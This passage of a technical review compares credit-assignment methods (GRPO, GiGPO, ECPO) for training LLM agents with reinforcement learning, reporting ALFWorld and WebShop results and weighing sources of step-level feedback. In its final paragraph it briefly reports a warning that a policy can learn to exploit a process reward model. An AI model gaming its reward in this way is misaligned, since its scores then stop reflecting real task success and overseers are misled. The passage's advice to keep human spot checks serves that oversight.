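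Li, Zhou and colleagues call this a bias, but in this example it behaves more like random error. If B had failed, its advantage would have been −1.73, so an action that succeeds half the time would receive about −0.68 on average, which correctly discourages it. But any single update can be far from that average. During training, the share of repeated states where some action occurs repeatedly while others may occur only once rose from 9% to 28%, because a better policy concentrates on a few actions. Rewards also fluctuated late in training.

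Their method, ECPO, first pools all visits with the same action and shrinks each action's average return towards the average for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_a = \frac{n_a \bar R_a + \kappa\,\mu_s}{n_a+\kappa}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of visits with action $a$, $\bar R_a$ is their average return, $\mu_s$ is the average return over all visits to the state, and $\kappa = 2$. B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.92, while A's rises only from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then divides the differences from $\mu_s$ by their standard deviation across actions. With only two actions, this undoes most of the shrinkage, and B's advantage becomes +1.34, higher than under GiGPO.

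The second component is a weight that compares the variance between actions with the total variance. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation in returns, so the weight is about 0.02 and B's step credit drops to 0.03. (The implementation also sets a minimum weight for some states, which this calculation leaves out.) Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the methods in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs:

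| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 52.6% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 87.5% | 64.6% | 90.8% | 72.4% |
| ECPO | 92.7% | 71.9% | 91.9% | 74.7% |

Step credit brought a larger gain than ECPO's further changes in every column. ECPO's added improvement is clear for the small model, but for the larger one it is about the size of the variation between runs. Shrinkage alone raised the small model's ALFWorld score to 89.8% and the weight alone raised it to 89.6%, so the full result required both. Scores also rose with ten episodes per group instead of eight, to 90.6% for GiGPO and 94.5% for ECPO.

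### Choosing a source of feedback

Noisy step labels can be better than an accurate final reward if the task is long enough. If only one of $T$ steps matters, the final reward takes about $T$ times as many episodes as perfect step labels, while step labels with random errors take about $1/J^2$ times as many. $J$ is the share of right steps labelled "right" minus the share of wrong steps labelled "right". The noisy labels therefore take fewer episodes than the final reward if $J > 1/\sqrt{T}$. If they are correct 65% of the time for both kinds of step, close to the accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured, $J$ is 0.30 and the break-even point is about 11 steps. This calculation is too optimistic for systematic errors, which don't average out.

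| Feedback | Horizon | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rewards only | Short tasks that the policy often completes | No step labels | Credits every step of a success, including the wrong ones |
| Monte Carlo labels | Medium, or longer if the environment can be restored | Several continuations per step, and an answer key | Rejects correct steps on hard questions and accepts repaired mistakes |
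| Model-judged steps | Long tasks, or tasks without an answer key | One reading of each solution by a strong model | Misses errors, often of the same kind |
| Human step labels | Any length that people can follow | Highest | Fewest errors, but usually too few labels for large-scale training |

For short math problems with a reliable checker, final rewards are the sensible default. Monte Carlo labels are a good second choice when the model solves a fair share of the questions. Agents that revisit the same states can use group comparisons, which add almost no overhead. In other long tasks, a model judge may be the only practical source of labels. Model size matters, since Ding and colleagues list ProcessBench scores of 61.2 for a general 72-billion-parameter judge and 19.9 for a 7-billion-parameter math model.

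The ProcessBench scores make the case for training policies on denoised labels look stronger than it is. The three denoising studies report how well their models find errors and select answers, and Xie and colleagues say they did not test theirs in reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit a process reward model. A developer who uses one should therefore keep the final reward in the objective and have people label a random sample of the policy's steps. With 400 labeled steps and an error rate near 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to compare two automatic labelers that differ substantially.
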